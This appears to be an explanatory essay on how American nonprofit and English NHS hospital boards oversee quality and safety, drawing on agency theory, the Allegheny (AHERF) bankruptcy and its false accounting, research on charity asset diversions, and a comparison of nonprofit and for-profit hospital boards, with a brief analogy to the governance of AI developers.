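# Nonprofit and hospital boards as overseers of quality and safety

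## How organisations without owners are governed

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control the organisation. Most American hospitals are nonprofits. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) cites a count of 6,093 hospitals in the United States, of which 1,214 are for-profit and about 1,100 belong to federal, state or local government. Nearly all the rest, some 3,800, are nonprofits. Each has a board of directors, who own no part of the hospital and are mostly unpaid. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and is legally responsible for the care that patients receive.

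Shareholders own an ordinary company and elect its directors, who answer to them. Shareholders can also sue directors and officers on the company's behalf, or sell their shares. If enough disappointed shareholders sell, the price falls, and an outsider can buy a majority cheaply and replace the board. Hwang and Lund explain that shareholders monitor managers because their own money is at risk. An executive who takes too much pay, for example, leaves less for dividends. Economists use the term "agency costs" for what an organisation loses when its managers serve their own interests, plus what it spends to prevent this. Nonprofits have managers too, but no shareholders to monitor them.

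### What replaces the shareholder

Nonprofits are defined by the non-distribution constraint, which requires them to keep any surplus and spend it on their purpose. The rule allows profits and large salaries but forbids dividends. A manager who saves money by running a ward with too few nurses therefore cannot simply pocket the saving. He may still get some of it through excessive pay and perks, which *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) identifies as other ways of diverting a surplus.

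Charities have no shareholders to elect directors, so in most of them the sitting directors choose new ones. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board. The arrangement can help a good board protect the charity's purpose for generations, but it also allows a weak board to keep appointing people like itself. Most states set no conditions on who may serve, but California allows no more than 49 per cent of a nonprofit's directors to be people the nonprofit pays.

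Directors of a charity owe it duties of care, loyalty and obedience. Care requires them to inform themselves and to be as attentive as a sensible person would be in their place. Loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests before their own. Obedience requires them to keep to the law and to the charity's stated purpose, so the directors of a children's hospital cannot switch to an unrelated business even if it would earn more.

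A company's shareholders can sue over a breach of such duties, but in a charity that power belongs mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Attorneys general can audit a charity's filings, and in many states they must approve the acquisition of a nonprofit hospital. Lewellen and colleagues note that some attorneys general have removed directors or dissolved nonprofits that diverted assets. In *Charitable Oversight*, Atkins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), a group of ten charity officials, add that the attorney general is often the only person who can bring a case.

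The offices that hold this power are small. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed them in 2013 and 2014 and counted about 355 lawyers and other staff across 48 jurisdictions. In 31 per cent of those jurisdictions the work took up less than one full-time post, and only 19 per cent had ten or more posts. The count is old, but Atkins and colleagues report that state resources have remained largely unchanged, while more than 300,000 new charities gained tax exemption between 2020 and 2023.

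These offices mostly work on matters other than patient safety. In the survey by Lott and colleagues, 62 per cent named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement and 36 per cent named governance. But hospitals raise little from the public. Donations make up about 1 per cent of annual revenue in Lewellen and colleagues' sample of 2,003 nonprofit hospitals. An office with two lawyers might well notice a hospital selling its buildings too cheaply, but it is unlikely to notice that one surgical team's patients are dying too often. That responsibility falls first to the board, then to health regulators and accreditors.

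Nonprofit hospitals have no full substitute for shareholders' right to sell. A nonprofit hospital can join a larger group, which passes control from one board to another without a sale of shares, but an outsider cannot buy the hospital without its directors' agreement. Lewellen and colleagues also found that a nonprofit hospital's quality of care was unrelated to whether another organisation acquired it.

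### Control through a parent

Some nonprofits have members, who vote much as shareholders do but have no money invested in the organisation. Hospital groups use membership to build chains of control, in which a nonprofit parent corporation is the local hospital's only voting member. This can give the parent the power to appoint the hospital's directors and amend its bylaws. If the parent can also remove directors, it can replace the whole local board at one meeting.

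The local hospital keeps its own board, whose members may know the building and the doctors well, but the parent organisation's board has the final say and may sit in another city. The parent's board usually chooses its own successors, so only the attorney general has authority over it.

A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company by holding its shares, an arrangement Hwang and Lund call an enterprise foundation. The foundation may own the whole company, or a minority of the shares with a majority of the votes, as the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey does. In the second case, outside shareholders can receive dividends but have limited influence over the company.

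### Why the form exists

Economists have offered two main reasons why for-profit hospitals have not driven out the nonprofits despite these gaps.

One explanation for organisations without owners starts with donors. Some people are willing to subsidise a service for others who could not afford it. They would be unwise to give the money to a firm whose owners could keep it, so they give to an organisation that has no owners. Taxpayers are in much the same position, because they forgo revenue when a hospital is exempt from tax.

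The legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of contract failure starts from buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. A patient in a nursing home may be too frail to assess her care or move elsewhere, and an insurer often pays the bill. A firm with shareholders can lower quality without her noticing and distribute the saving to them. The motive to do so is weaker in a nonprofit because nobody can take the saving as a dividend. David Easley and Maureen O'Hara modelled the same problem in 1983. According to Lewellen and colleagues' summary of their result, the nonprofit form has the drawback of giving control to insiders with their own aims, but it can still be the best available form where buyers are least able to judge quality.

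The choice of theory affects what a board should track. If hospitals are nonprofit because of donors, the board should track how much charity the hospital provides, but if they are nonprofit because of buyers, it should track the quality of care. In a footnote, Lewellen and colleagues state the assumption behind tracking quality, which is that the board can judge it better than patients can, for instance because it sees internal data.

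Their own figures, for 2001 to 2018, give the donor theory little support. Charity care took 1.7 per cent of expenses at nonprofit hospitals and 1.8 per cent at for-profit ones. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, made up 18.9 per cent of admissions at nonprofits and 16.5 per cent at for-profits. Hospitals tend to lose money on these patients. As the buyers' theory predicts, nonprofits scored higher on an index of quality built from deaths, readmissions and patients' opinions. They averaged 0.08 and for-profits −0.29, where zero is roughly the average hospital. But these averages are not adjusted for the many other differences between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals.

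Critics have disputed the buyers' theory since at least 1982, when Ira Ellman replied to Hansmann in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that contract failure explains why donors need nonprofits but confuses the case of customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms. Hwang and Lund object that the form also flourishes where buyers can judge what they are buying, citing Mahle, a German maker of car parts that a foundation owns almost entirely. They suggest that a sincerely held purpose partly replaces shareholders by giving managers a direction, motivating staff and giving outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. They may be right, but they measure success mostly by survival and profit, and an organisation can do well on both while its patients come to harm.

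### Separating those who act from those who check

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen ask how an organisation survives when its decision-makers do not bear the consequences of their decisions. They use the term "residual claim" for the right to whatever is left once an organisation has met its fixed obligations. A company's shareholders hold this claim, but nobody holds it in a nonprofit.

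In "Separation of Ownership and Control" (1983), Fama and Jensen divide every decision into four steps. Someone proposes it (initiation), someone approves it (ratification), someone carries it out (implementation), and someone measures how it went and rewards or punishes accordingly (monitoring). Initiation and implementation make up decision management, while ratification and monitoring make up decision control. They hypothesise that organisations whose managers do not hold the residual claim survive by giving management and control of the same decision to different people. If a hospital's surgeons and chief executive propose a new unit and then run it, someone else should approve it and review its results, and at the top of the hospital that role belongs to the board.

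Fama and Jensen also predict that nonprofit boards will have few insiders and consist mainly of substantial donors who serve without pay. They argue that because no takeover threatens a nonprofit's managers, a board of insiders and their chosen experts would not reassure anyone, whereas donors' gifts show that they take the task seriously.

This fits an art museum better than a modern hospital, where donors supply about 1% of revenue and employed doctors often sit on the board. Fama and Jensen's account of universities is closer to the hospital case. University trustees are rarely experts in teaching or research. The staff hold the knowledge needed to judge a department, which Fama and Jensen call specific information, meaning detailed knowledge that is difficult to pass on. The trustees therefore rely on internal reports from faculty senates and appointments committees, and on reviews by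 academics from other institutions. A lay board can keep control formally separate from management and still depend on the staff it oversees for nearly all its information.

### Board, chief executive and medical staff

The separation is more awkward still in American hospitals, where power is divided among the board, the chief executive and the doctors. *Hospital governance accountability structure* (Jalilvand, Raeisi and Shaarbafchizadeh, 2024), a review of research on public hospitals in many countries, describes decision-making as diffuse, with boards, administrators and physicians all involved. The board holds legal authority and the chief executive runs the organisation. The doctors have traditionally stood somewhat apart from both. Many held privileges, meaning permission to admit and treat patients in the hospital, without ever being employees, and they formed an organised medical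 staff with its own bylaws, officers and committees. That body examines the credentials of new doctors, reviews the work of existing ones and advises the board on both. Jalilvand and colleagues note that, as a result, the administration is legally responsible for monitoring quality and safety but delegates the monitoring to the medical staff.

In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the argument, long available to hospitals, that a doctor's mistakes were the doctor's responsibility alone. Dorrence Darling, an 18-year-old student, had broken his leg in a college football game in 1960, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast. Over the following days Darling's toes swelled, darkened and lost feeling. By the time he reached a larger hospital, two weeks after the injury, much of the tissue was dead, and surgeons eventually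 amputated the leg below the knee. The hospital argued that only doctors can practise medicine and that it had done its part by choosing its doctors with care. The court held that a jury could find the hospital itself negligent, either because its nurses had not checked the circulation in the leg often enough or because it had not required a review of the treatment or a second opinion. The court also ended Illinois charities' protection from such claims.

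Federal rules now require any hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, to have an effective governing body that is legally responsible for how the hospital is run. This body, the board, appoints the chief executive and, after considering the medical staff's recommendations, the doctors. The rules make the medical staff responsible for the quality of medical care, and the board must ensure that the staff is accountable to it for that quality. The board must therefore hold to account a group whose work it mostly cannot assess. A banker on the board, for example, can judge a surgeon's technique only by asking other surgeons, who may be that surgeon's partners or rivals.

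### The English hospital board

English hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) have a different kind of board. An NHS trust is a public body, not a charity, and it belongs in this comparison only because no board member holds a stake in it. *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* (Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical board as having 10 to 15 members. Some are executives, such as the chief executive and the finance director. The others are non-executive directors, who are outside the management team and whose role is to hold it to account. Both groups set strategy together, so the executives help to govern the organisation they manage.

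NHS providers are accountable to a government minister, the Secretary of State for Health. In 2017, 142 of the 242 providers were foundation trusts, which have somewhat more independence and a separate council of governors that appoints the non-executive directors. Jones and colleagues report that people generally regard this local accountability as weak.

They also distinguish assurance, which is evidence that the hospital is meeting minimum standards, from improvement, which is systematic work to make care better. Boards leave much of the detail to a quality committee, a subcommittee that examines clinical quality and safety. Among the 15 organisations the researchers observed, the boards they rated highly left close scrutiny to this committee and discussed only the issues it referred to them. At one organisation with a low rating, the committee had been short of the members it needed to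 make decisions at three meetings, and the board was trying to do the committee's work itself.

### What a board can count

Boards judge quality mainly by two kinds of measure. A process measure is the share of patients who received a recommended step of care, such as aspirin on arrival for a heart attack. An outcome measure records what happened to patients, such as death or readmission within 30 days. Process measures are easier to act on because a missed step shows what to fix, but a hospital can perform every recommended step and still have patients die whom another hospital would have saved. Outcome measures track what patients care about, but they also depend on how ill the patients were to begin with, so a raw death rate will make a hospital that accepts the hardest cases look worse than it is.

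Risk adjustment corrects for this. The federal agency that runs Medicare publishes 30-day death and readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, adjusted for patients' age, medical history and other conditions. The agency's models are elaborate, but a small example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose that across the country 2 per cent of low-risk patients and 12 per cent of high-risk patients die, and the overall death rate is 7 per cent. Two imaginary hospitals treat 1,000 patients each.

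| Invented figures | Northside | Southside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 300 |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 700 |
| Deaths | 52 | 81 |
| Raw death rate | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Deaths expected at national rates | 16 + 24 = 40 | 6 + 84 = 90 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Risk-adjusted rate (ratio × 7%) | 9.1% | 6.3% |

Northside had 30 per cent more deaths than expected for the patients it treated, and Southside had 10 per cent fewer, although Northside looks safer on the raw figures.

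The adjustment is only as accurate as the patient records it uses. If Northside's staff reclassified 100 low-risk patients as high-risk, the expected deaths would rise from 40 to 50 and the ratio would fall to 1.04, even though the same 52 people had died. Lewellen and colleagues cite studies suggesting that some hospitals recorded their patients as sicker to escape a federal penalty for high readmissions.

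Small numbers are a separate difficulty. In a unit with four expected deaths a year, six deaths is 50 per cent above the expected number, yet chance alone would produce six or more in about one year in five. Both the director who sees that figure and the doctor who presents it can reasonably attribute it to bad luck.

### The comparison with AI developers

At two AI developers, people chosen to serve a mission also oversee safety. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company, elects some of the directors. Hwang and Lund count both companies as nonprofit enterprises, along with hospitals and foundation-owned breweries.

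The likeness to hospitals is more specific on safety. Members of either body have no personal share in the profits, so they neither gain when a risk pays off nor lose money when they overlook one. They depend on specialists who know far more than they do and who work for the organisation they oversee. If the members make a mistake, most of the harm falls on people who had no vote in choosing them.

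The usefulness of this comparison depends on why hospital boards have missed harm, which is an empirical question. If the cause was the features they share with AI developers, their record should apply to those developers, at least in part. If the causes were peculiar to hospitals, such as a profession that largely polices itself, the record may apply poorly. The comparison could also overstate how well AI developers' boards would do, because hospital boards have had the advantage of an outside agency that counts their patients' deaths and publishes the results.

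## The Allegheny bankruptcy and the record of charity boards

On 21 July 1998 the Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation (AHERF), a nonprofit parent based in Pittsburgh, filed for bankruptcy along with four of its subsidiaries. *The fall of the house of AHERF* (Burns, 2000) called it the country's largest nonprofit health care failure. Allegheny had an audit committee and a major accounting firm as its auditor, and five of its directors had been directors or executives of a large bank. Yet the board did not understand how bad the finances were until the last few months.

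Accounts of Allegheny's debt differ. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation* (2000) gives $1.3 billion, a figure taken from the bankruptcy papers. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *AHERF It May Have Started with a Bang but Did It End*, by two lawyers whose firm represented Allegheny in the bankruptcy, gives $1.5 billion. The $1.3 billion figure is better documented.

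### Growth by acquisition

In the 1980s Allegheny consisted mainly of one prosperous Pittsburgh hospital, Allegheny General. *The Patient Died*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Burns's study, reports that the hospital had only $67 million of debt and a 15 per cent profit margin. Sherif Abdelhak became chief executive in 1986 with a mandate to build a leading centre of medical teaching and research. Allegheny bought a medical college and two hospitals in Philadelphia in 1987, four more hospitals in 1991, a second medical college and its hospital in 1993, and the six hospitals of the Graduate Health System in 1996 and 1997. By then Allegheny had about $2 billion in annual revenue and 29,500 employees.

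Allegheny planned to build an "integrated delivery system". Ambro (2010) explains the theory in *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors of Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation*, a federal appeals court opinion. Medical schools would supply the hospitals with trainee doctors, family doctors would refer patients to the hospitals, and the hospitals would profit from expensive specialist treatment. Most of the hospitals and practices were losing money when Allegheny bought them, and it expected to turn the hospitals round through better management and bulk purchasing.

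The savings did not come. Rival systems were bidding for the same family doctors, so Allegheny often overpaid. Two contracts filed in court gave the doctors $70,000 to $150,000 for their practices' assets and salaries of $220,000 to $250,000 for five years, but provided no way to monitor how much they worked. Two insurers held 74 per cent of Philadelphia's managed-care market, in which insurers bargain with hospitals over prices, and could hold payments down. In 1997 private insurers and the government programmes both cut their payment rates.

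### What the directors saw

The parent's board had 25 to 35 members, while consultants recommended 13 to 17. Ten boards with few members in common were responsible for Allegheny's operations. Allegheny was the sole member, in the sense described earlier, of most of these subsidiaries, and it ran their finances centrally. Its bylaws let executives move cash from one hospital to another without the first hospital's consent and without telling the parent's board. A forensic accountant working for the creditors later concluded that the chief executive and the finance chief had deliberately divided financial work so that nobody else could see all of it.

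Allegheny's subsidiaries also borrowed in separate "obligated groups". Each member was liable for all of its group's debt, but the parent was not. The Philadelphia hospitals bought before 1996 formed the Delaware Valley group, where the most serious false accounting began.

A hospital counts unpaid patient bills as an asset, minus a reserve for bills it does not expect to collect. Raising the reserve reduces that year's profit. In October 1996 Allegheny decided to write off about $81 million of Delaware Valley's unpaid bills, which should have cut the group's profit for the year to June 1996 by about $40 million. Its executives had not yet published that year's accounts but left the profit unchanged. By June 1997 the write-offs had reached $111 million. To cover them, the executives transferred $99.6 million of reserves from the newly acquired Graduate hospitals. A separate company outside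 Allegheny's consolidated accounts had held those hospitals when the reserves were created, so creating them never reduced Allegheny's reported profit.

The parent's 1997 profit also included $54.7 million from the Lockhart Trusts, a group of five charitable trusts. Allegheny could spend the trusts' income but not their capital gains. The independent trustee had explained this restriction in a letter in November 1996, which senior executives discussed, but they changed nothing. The table shows the reported profits, the SEC's estimates of the overstatement, and, in the last column, the difference between the two.

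| US$ million, year to June | Reported profit | Overstatement | Corrected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware Valley, 1996 (before exceptional items) | 27.0 | 40.0 | −13.0 |
| Delaware Valley, 1997 | 23.7 | 59.6 | −35.9 |
| Allegheny as a whole, 1997 | 21.9 | 114.3 | −92.4 |

Allegheny settled without admitting or denying these findings. The auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had approved both years' accounts in opinions addressed to the board.

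Credit ratings were also falsely reassuring. In 1996 Allegheny refinanced Delaware Valley's debt and insured the new bonds, which gave them the top rating, Aaa. Burns warned that hospital trustees might not realise that this rating reflected the insurer's finances. Moody's, the rating agency, had a low opinion of the hospitals themselves, but it customarily published such opinions only at the borrower's request. It published this one, a B3 rating, well below investment grade, 13 days before the bankruptcy.

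Still, the directors had reason to worry even if they did not detect the fraud. A profit of $21.9 million on revenue of about $2 billion is a margin of roughly 1 per cent, and competing hospitals were making 6 to 12 per cent. In 1997 the board discovered the hidden cash transfers. It set up a committee to approve future ones but left Abdelhak in his post, and in April 1998 he made another without approval. That month he also ordered the early repayment of an $89 million loan from a group of banks that included Mellon, again without asking the board. All five directors with ties to a bank were current or former Mellon directors or executives, and one of them, Mellon's former chairman, chaired Allegheny's board.

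The repayment may well have made the cash shortage worse. According to Ambro, though, most directors were first alarmed when suppliers began complaining to board members that Allegheny was not paying them, and doctors threatened to leave over the lack of resources at Allegheny General. The board dismissed Abdelhak and the finance chief, David McConnell, in early June 1998, six weeks before Allegheny went bankrupt.

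The creditors argued that honest accounts would have led the board to act sooner, and that the false profits were meant to prevent this. But the directors had supported a decade of acquisitions, and Burns points out that consultants and the trade press were recommending the same strategy to everyone. Honest accounts would probably have stopped the last and worst purchase, the Graduate hospitals, whose debts Burns thought unmanageable. It is harder to say whether they would have saved the rest.

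### Charitable funds and the lawsuits

The misuse of restricted gifts took two forms. Allegheny counted the Lockhart money as income, but the trustee never sold or handed over the investments, so the trusts stayed intact. In other cases, the money itself seems to have been taken. Pennsylvania's deputy attorney general said that eight Philadelphia hospitals had held $206 million of charitable assets, mostly endowments and other restricted accounts, and that these appeared "to have been raided". TribLive's *AHERF deal gives 90M to creditors* reports that under a later settlement the attorney general's office expected a first payment of just over $20 million, to be shared among three health systems and the endowments.

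*Lessons from the Allegheny Bankruptcy* (Burns, 2000) reports that Tenet, a for-profit chain, bought eight of the hospitals for $345 million, although earlier bids had suggested they were worth at least $500 million. Ordinary creditors recovered about 12 cents on the dollar.

The creditors also sued Coopers & Lybrand's successor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, on Allegheny's behalf for more than $1 billion, alleging that the auditors had known the accounts were false. The firm replied that the law treats an organisation as knowing what its executives know, so Allegheny had in effect deceived itself and could not blame its auditor. A federal trial judge accepted this defence in 2007, according to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's opinion in *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors of Allegheny Health Education and Research Foundation* (Saylor, 2010). The judge reasoned that the fraud had helped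 Allegheny to grow, at least for a time, and that the board had approved the strategy.

The creditors based their reply on Allegheny's nonprofit status. False profits can raise a company's share price and so help it buy other businesses with its shares, but Allegheny had no shares. The creditors said that the people who gained were its executives, whose bonuses were tied to net income. The Pennsylvania court ruled that an auditor who had not dealt with its client in good faith could not use the defence, because an organisation's governing body needs honest financial information. The federal appeals court then sent the case back to the trial judge to examine whether the auditors had acted in good faith. Neither of these 2010 rulings decided whether the auditors had colluded in the fraud.

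The penalties for individuals were light. Pennsylvania's attorney general brought nearly 1,500 charges against Abdelhak, who pleaded no contest to one misdemeanour count of misusing charitable funds. He was sentenced to 11 to 23 months in jail and left on parole after about three. McConnell avoided a trial by entering a programme for first offenders, and he paid the SEC $40,000. Three former auditors accepted temporary professional bans, and one also paid $40,000. None of the men who settled with the SEC admitted wrongdoing.

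### How common diversions are, and which charities report them

Since 2008, most larger American charities have had to report on Form 990, their public tax return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whether they became aware during the year of a significant diversion of assets. A diversion is any unauthorised use, including theft, so spending an endowment on the wrong purpose would count even if nobody profited personally. Had this requirement existed earlier, it might have exposed part of what happened at Allegheny. A diversion is significant if it exceeds 5 per cent of the charity's gross receipts, 5 per cent of its total assets, or $250,000, whichever is smallest. For a charity with receipts of $400,000 and larger assets, the threshold is $20,000. For a system of Allegheny's size, it would have been $250,000, or about 0.01 per cent of revenue.

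In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015) used the answers to test whether governance affects the risk of diversion. They began with 1,177 reported diversions that the *Washington Post* had collected from returns filed between 2008 and 2012. After removing organisations that were not public charities, incomplete returns and charities that had ticked the box by mistake, they had 764 reports from 682 charities. They matched each report with a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported no diversion. They then compared the two groups on eleven features of governance, first separately and then together in a regression that also controlled for size, age, growth, the share of spending that went on the mission and the number of kinds of income.

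| Feature | Charities reporting a diversion | Matched charities | Linked to fewer reports, all features together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board receives Form 990 before filing | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Independent audit | 52% | 67% | Yes |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | No |
| Independent directors (average share of board) | 81% | 84% | No |
| No family or business ties among key people | 77% | 81% | No |
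| Written conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | Yes |
| Whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | No |
| Management kept in-house | 86% | 92% | Yes |
| Publicly traded debt (municipal bonds) | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| Government grants | 46% | 33% | Yes |
| Restricted donations | 40% | 51% | Yes |

A feature marked "no" in the last column may still be useful, because each of those four features was associated with fewer diversions when Harris and colleagues tested it without the other governance measures. Audit committees and audits, for instance, mostly occur together, which makes them hard to separate in a regression. Independent directors are hard to test because at least half of the charities in each group had boards made up entirely of them, which leaves little variation to study.

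Harris and colleagues report that public debt was associated with a 38 per cent lower likelihood of a diversion, and an audit with a likelihood about 35 per cent lower. These figures appear to be the regression coefficients, −0.379 and −0.350, read as percentages. In a logistic regression, which their method section describes, a coefficient of −0.379 multiplies the odds by e^−0.379, or about 0.68. The odds are therefore about 32 per cent lower with public debt and, by the same calculation, 30 per cent lower with an audit. Harris and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. Their finding on restricted donations would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level on a two-tailed test.

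Government grants are the weakest of the "yes" results. Charities with diversions were more likely to have grants, and the relationship reverses only after the regression controls for the number of kinds of income. A grant counts as one of those kinds. Each extra kind adds 0.791 to the score that predicts a diversion, and a grant subtracts only 0.377, so adding a grant to existing income still raises a charity's predicted risk. The sounder reading is that complicated finances go with more diversions, and that grant-makers' checks may offset some of this.

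Allegheny would have looked safe on several of these measures. It had an audit, an audit committee, restricted gifts and at least thirteen bond issues with more than $900 million outstanding. The study links these features only to a lower risk, so the case does not refute it. The study also covers a different population. Half of the reported diversions came from charities that spent less than $1 million a year, and only 20 of the 764 came from hospitals. The core of the Allegheny case was falsified accounts, which are the rarest type of nonprofit fraud and involve the largest sums. Earlier research cited by Harris and colleagues found that theft and similar misuse made up over 95 per cent of nonprofit fraud cases.

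Two other features of Allegheny's board were less unusual. Francie Ostrower's 2007 survey for the Urban Institute, *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, found that charities often bought goods or services from their own board members, and that the largest charities did so most. Many said they had paid less than the market price, though these reports came from the people who made the deals. A bank director on a hospital's board may help it borrow cheaply, but the conflict of interest becomes dangerous when the hospital cannot pay all its creditors and must choose whom to pay first.

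A large board is not always a bad sign. Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012), in *Nonprofit Boards*, found that nonprofits with more programmes had larger boards. Larger boards were associated with more spending on programmes and better fundraising, but also with weaker links between managers' pay and results. Allegheny's size and variety could therefore explain its 25 to 35 directors. The more specific fault was that so few people sat on more than one of its boards.

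### What self-reporting misses

A diversion appears on Form 990 only if it happens, someone detects it and the charity reports it. All three steps can vary with the quality of governance. Suppose that 10 in every 100 badly run charities suffer a diversion and detect 30 per cent of them, while 4 in every 100 well-run charities suffer one and detect 75 per cent. If charities report every diversion they detect, each group will report three per 100 charities. The two groups would look equally safe on the return, although diversions are two and a half times as common in the first.

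Harris and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that it works against them, because better detection should make well-governed charities report more thefts, and they found that these charities reported fewer. That is a fair defence of their positive results, but it makes the negative ones harder to interpret. Organisations most often discover fraud through tips, so a whistleblower policy could deter some thefts and expose others, with little net change in the number reported. Kristy Holtfreter's earlier study of 128 frauds, which Harris and colleagues summarise, found smaller losses where the organisation had an anonymous hotline. A charity may also have a written policy but no working system to carry it out.

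Charities do not always complete the form properly. Harris and colleagues cite a study of frauds covered in the press, which found that charities left 10 per cent of the cases off their returns. Of Harris and colleagues' own 764 reports, only 319 gave an amount, averaging $1.5 million, and 38 per cent did not identify who was responsible. Some of the charities were victims of outsiders. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The WaPo Diversions Story Part II* argues that the real scandal in the database was the number of nonprofits caught in investment frauds, which is a failure of judgement more than of control over staff.

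Allegheny would probably have answered "no" in 1997. The executives who controlled its accounts already knew about the trustee's letter and had decided to do nothing. A board that reviewed the return before filing would have been reading those executives' figures.

### From money to other kinds of harm

Some of these findings apply only to money. Auditors follow detailed and widely accepted rules, which later allowed the SEC to calculate the overstatement closely. Lenders check that a charity can repay them, and a hospital with poor surgeons may repay its debts on time for years. Audits and public debt, the two governance features with the largest credible effects in the study, are therefore weak evidence of whether a board would notice patients coming to harm.

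Other boards can have the same problems with information as Allegheny's. Its directors judged the executives by figures that the executives had produced, and the auditor, the main independent check, started from the same figures. A board that oversees safety through its managers' reports also relies on the people it is judging. A parent organization's board has a similar problem when it receives one combined figure for many hospitals, because good results in most of them can hide a bad unit in one.

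The board's response in 1997 is also relevant outside finance. After it found that its chief executive was moving money in secret, the board made a rule that he must ask permission, which he was able to ignore in April 1998. Such a rule needs someone other than the chief executive to watch the accounts and report directly to the board.

The warnings that finally reached the directors came from suppliers and doctors who bypassed the executives. This route worked because suppliers know when a bill has gone unpaid and have good reason to complain. Patients and their families often cannot judge care so easily, so a board that relies on their complaints could go years without learning of poor care.

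## How American nonprofit hospital boards differ from for-profit ones

Allegheny's board of 25 to 35 directors was an extreme case of a common pattern. Large nonprofit hospital systems have 19.8 directors on average, while publicly traded for-profit systems have 9.0, according to *Control Without Ownership*, by Lewellen and colleagues. They compare the two kinds of board and find little else that might discipline the people who run nonprofit hospitals. They also find that nonprofits score better on quality of care, which at first seems hard to reconcile with their other findings.

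The researchers used separate samples for different questions because most for-profit hospitals publish nothing about their own boards. They studied chief executives' pay and departures using the tax returns of 2,003 nonprofit hospitals from 2000 to 2018. They compared the boards of 21 nonprofit systems that had at least 3,000 beds with those of 14 publicly traded for-profit systems from 2009 to 2018. They tracked takeovers among 3,209 nonprofit and 1,082 for-profit hospitals from 2001 to 2018. Only the takeover data allow the same test on large numbers of both kinds of hospital. The board comparison covers only 35 systems, and the for-profit systems are about twice as big, with a median of 8,650 beds against 4,010. After adjusting for size, the difference between nonprofit and for-profit boards is still almost 11 directors.

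### Who sits on the board

The last three rows of the table come from another sample, the directors of 14 large systems of each kind in 2019. In those rows, "outside" directors have no job or business relationship with the system.

| | Nonprofit systems | For-profit systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors, average | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| Directors, median | 16 | 9 |
| Executives on the board, average | 1.3 | 1.4 |
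| Other employees, average | 1.2 | 0 |
| Other directors with conflicts of interest, average | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Share of directors who are not independent | 19% | 21% |
| Median yearly pay of a non-employee director | nothing | $270,000 |
| Median shareholding of such a director | none | $594,000 |
| Outside directors who have worked in a hospital | 25% | 47% |
| Outside directors who have worked in healthcare | 39% | 61% |
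| Outside directors whose current job is in finance | 12% | 28% |

Insiders make up about the same share of nonprofit and for-profit hospital boards, although Lewellen and colleagues conclude that nonprofit boards have "weaker independence". Nonprofit boards have more insiders mainly because they are larger. On for-profit boards, most insiders are executives. Nonprofit boards have about as many executives, but their insiders also include other employees, most of them doctors, and people with business or family ties to the hospital.

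Doctors on a board can judge clinical matters that a banker cannot. In the 2019 sample, about 21 per cent of nonprofit directors had a medical degree, compared with about 14 per cent of for-profit directors. But roughly 31 of the 55 doctors on the nonprofit boards had a job or business relationship with the system, while all the doctors on the for-profit boards were outsiders. Nonprofit boards therefore have more clinical knowledge, but more than half of it comes from people whose colleagues the board is supposed to oversee.

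Nonprofit and for-profit boards in the 2019 sample had about the same number of outside directors with hospital experience, even though the percentages differed. The average nonprofit board had about 15 outside directors, a quarter of whom had hospital experience, while the average for-profit board had about 8, almost half of whom did. Both come to about four people, but in large nonprofit systems those four sit among many more outside directors who lack that experience. A quality committee might solve much of this problem by bringing the four together.

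Pay is the sharpest difference. Few nonprofits pay their directors, and the highest basic fee in the sample was $63,000 a year. Lewellen and colleagues infer that nonprofit directors have less reason to put effort into monitoring. That seems right for monitoring profits but is less clear for patient safety, because for-profit directors who own shares gain from anything that raises the share price. They would lose money if patients' deaths caused a scandal, but they might also lose money if the hospital hired the extra nurses needed to prevent those deaths.

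Nonprofit hospitals may need their large, unpaid boards because directors have to raise money, represent the community and pursue several aims at once. Fundraising is a poor reason, though, because hospitals depend so little on donations. Or the boards may have grown too big because there were no shareholders to object.

One of Lewellen and colleagues' tests also gives some support to the idea of inertia. From 2014, many states extended Medicaid to more people, which raised Medicaid patients' share of inpatient days at nonprofit hospitals by 3.5 percentage points and reduced spending on charity care. This should have made experience with government programmes more valuable to a board and fundraising less valuable, yet boards did not change in size, share of insiders or turnover. However, the data end in 2018, and a board that replaces about an eighth of its members each year may need longer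 to change.

### What boards reward and what they punish

A board that cares about quality can raise the chief executive's pay when care improves, or replace the chief executive when care gets worse. Lewellen and colleagues tested whether boards do either.

The pay regression related the logarithm of the chief executive's earnings to the hospital's profit margin, share of Medicaid patients, charity care and quality index in the previous year. (With a logarithm, small coefficients can be read as percentages.) Each hospital also had its own baseline, called a fixed effect, so the regression compares a hospital's good years with its own bad years rather than with the results of a richer hospital in another city. Other controls included revenue, admissions and the chief executive's time in the job.

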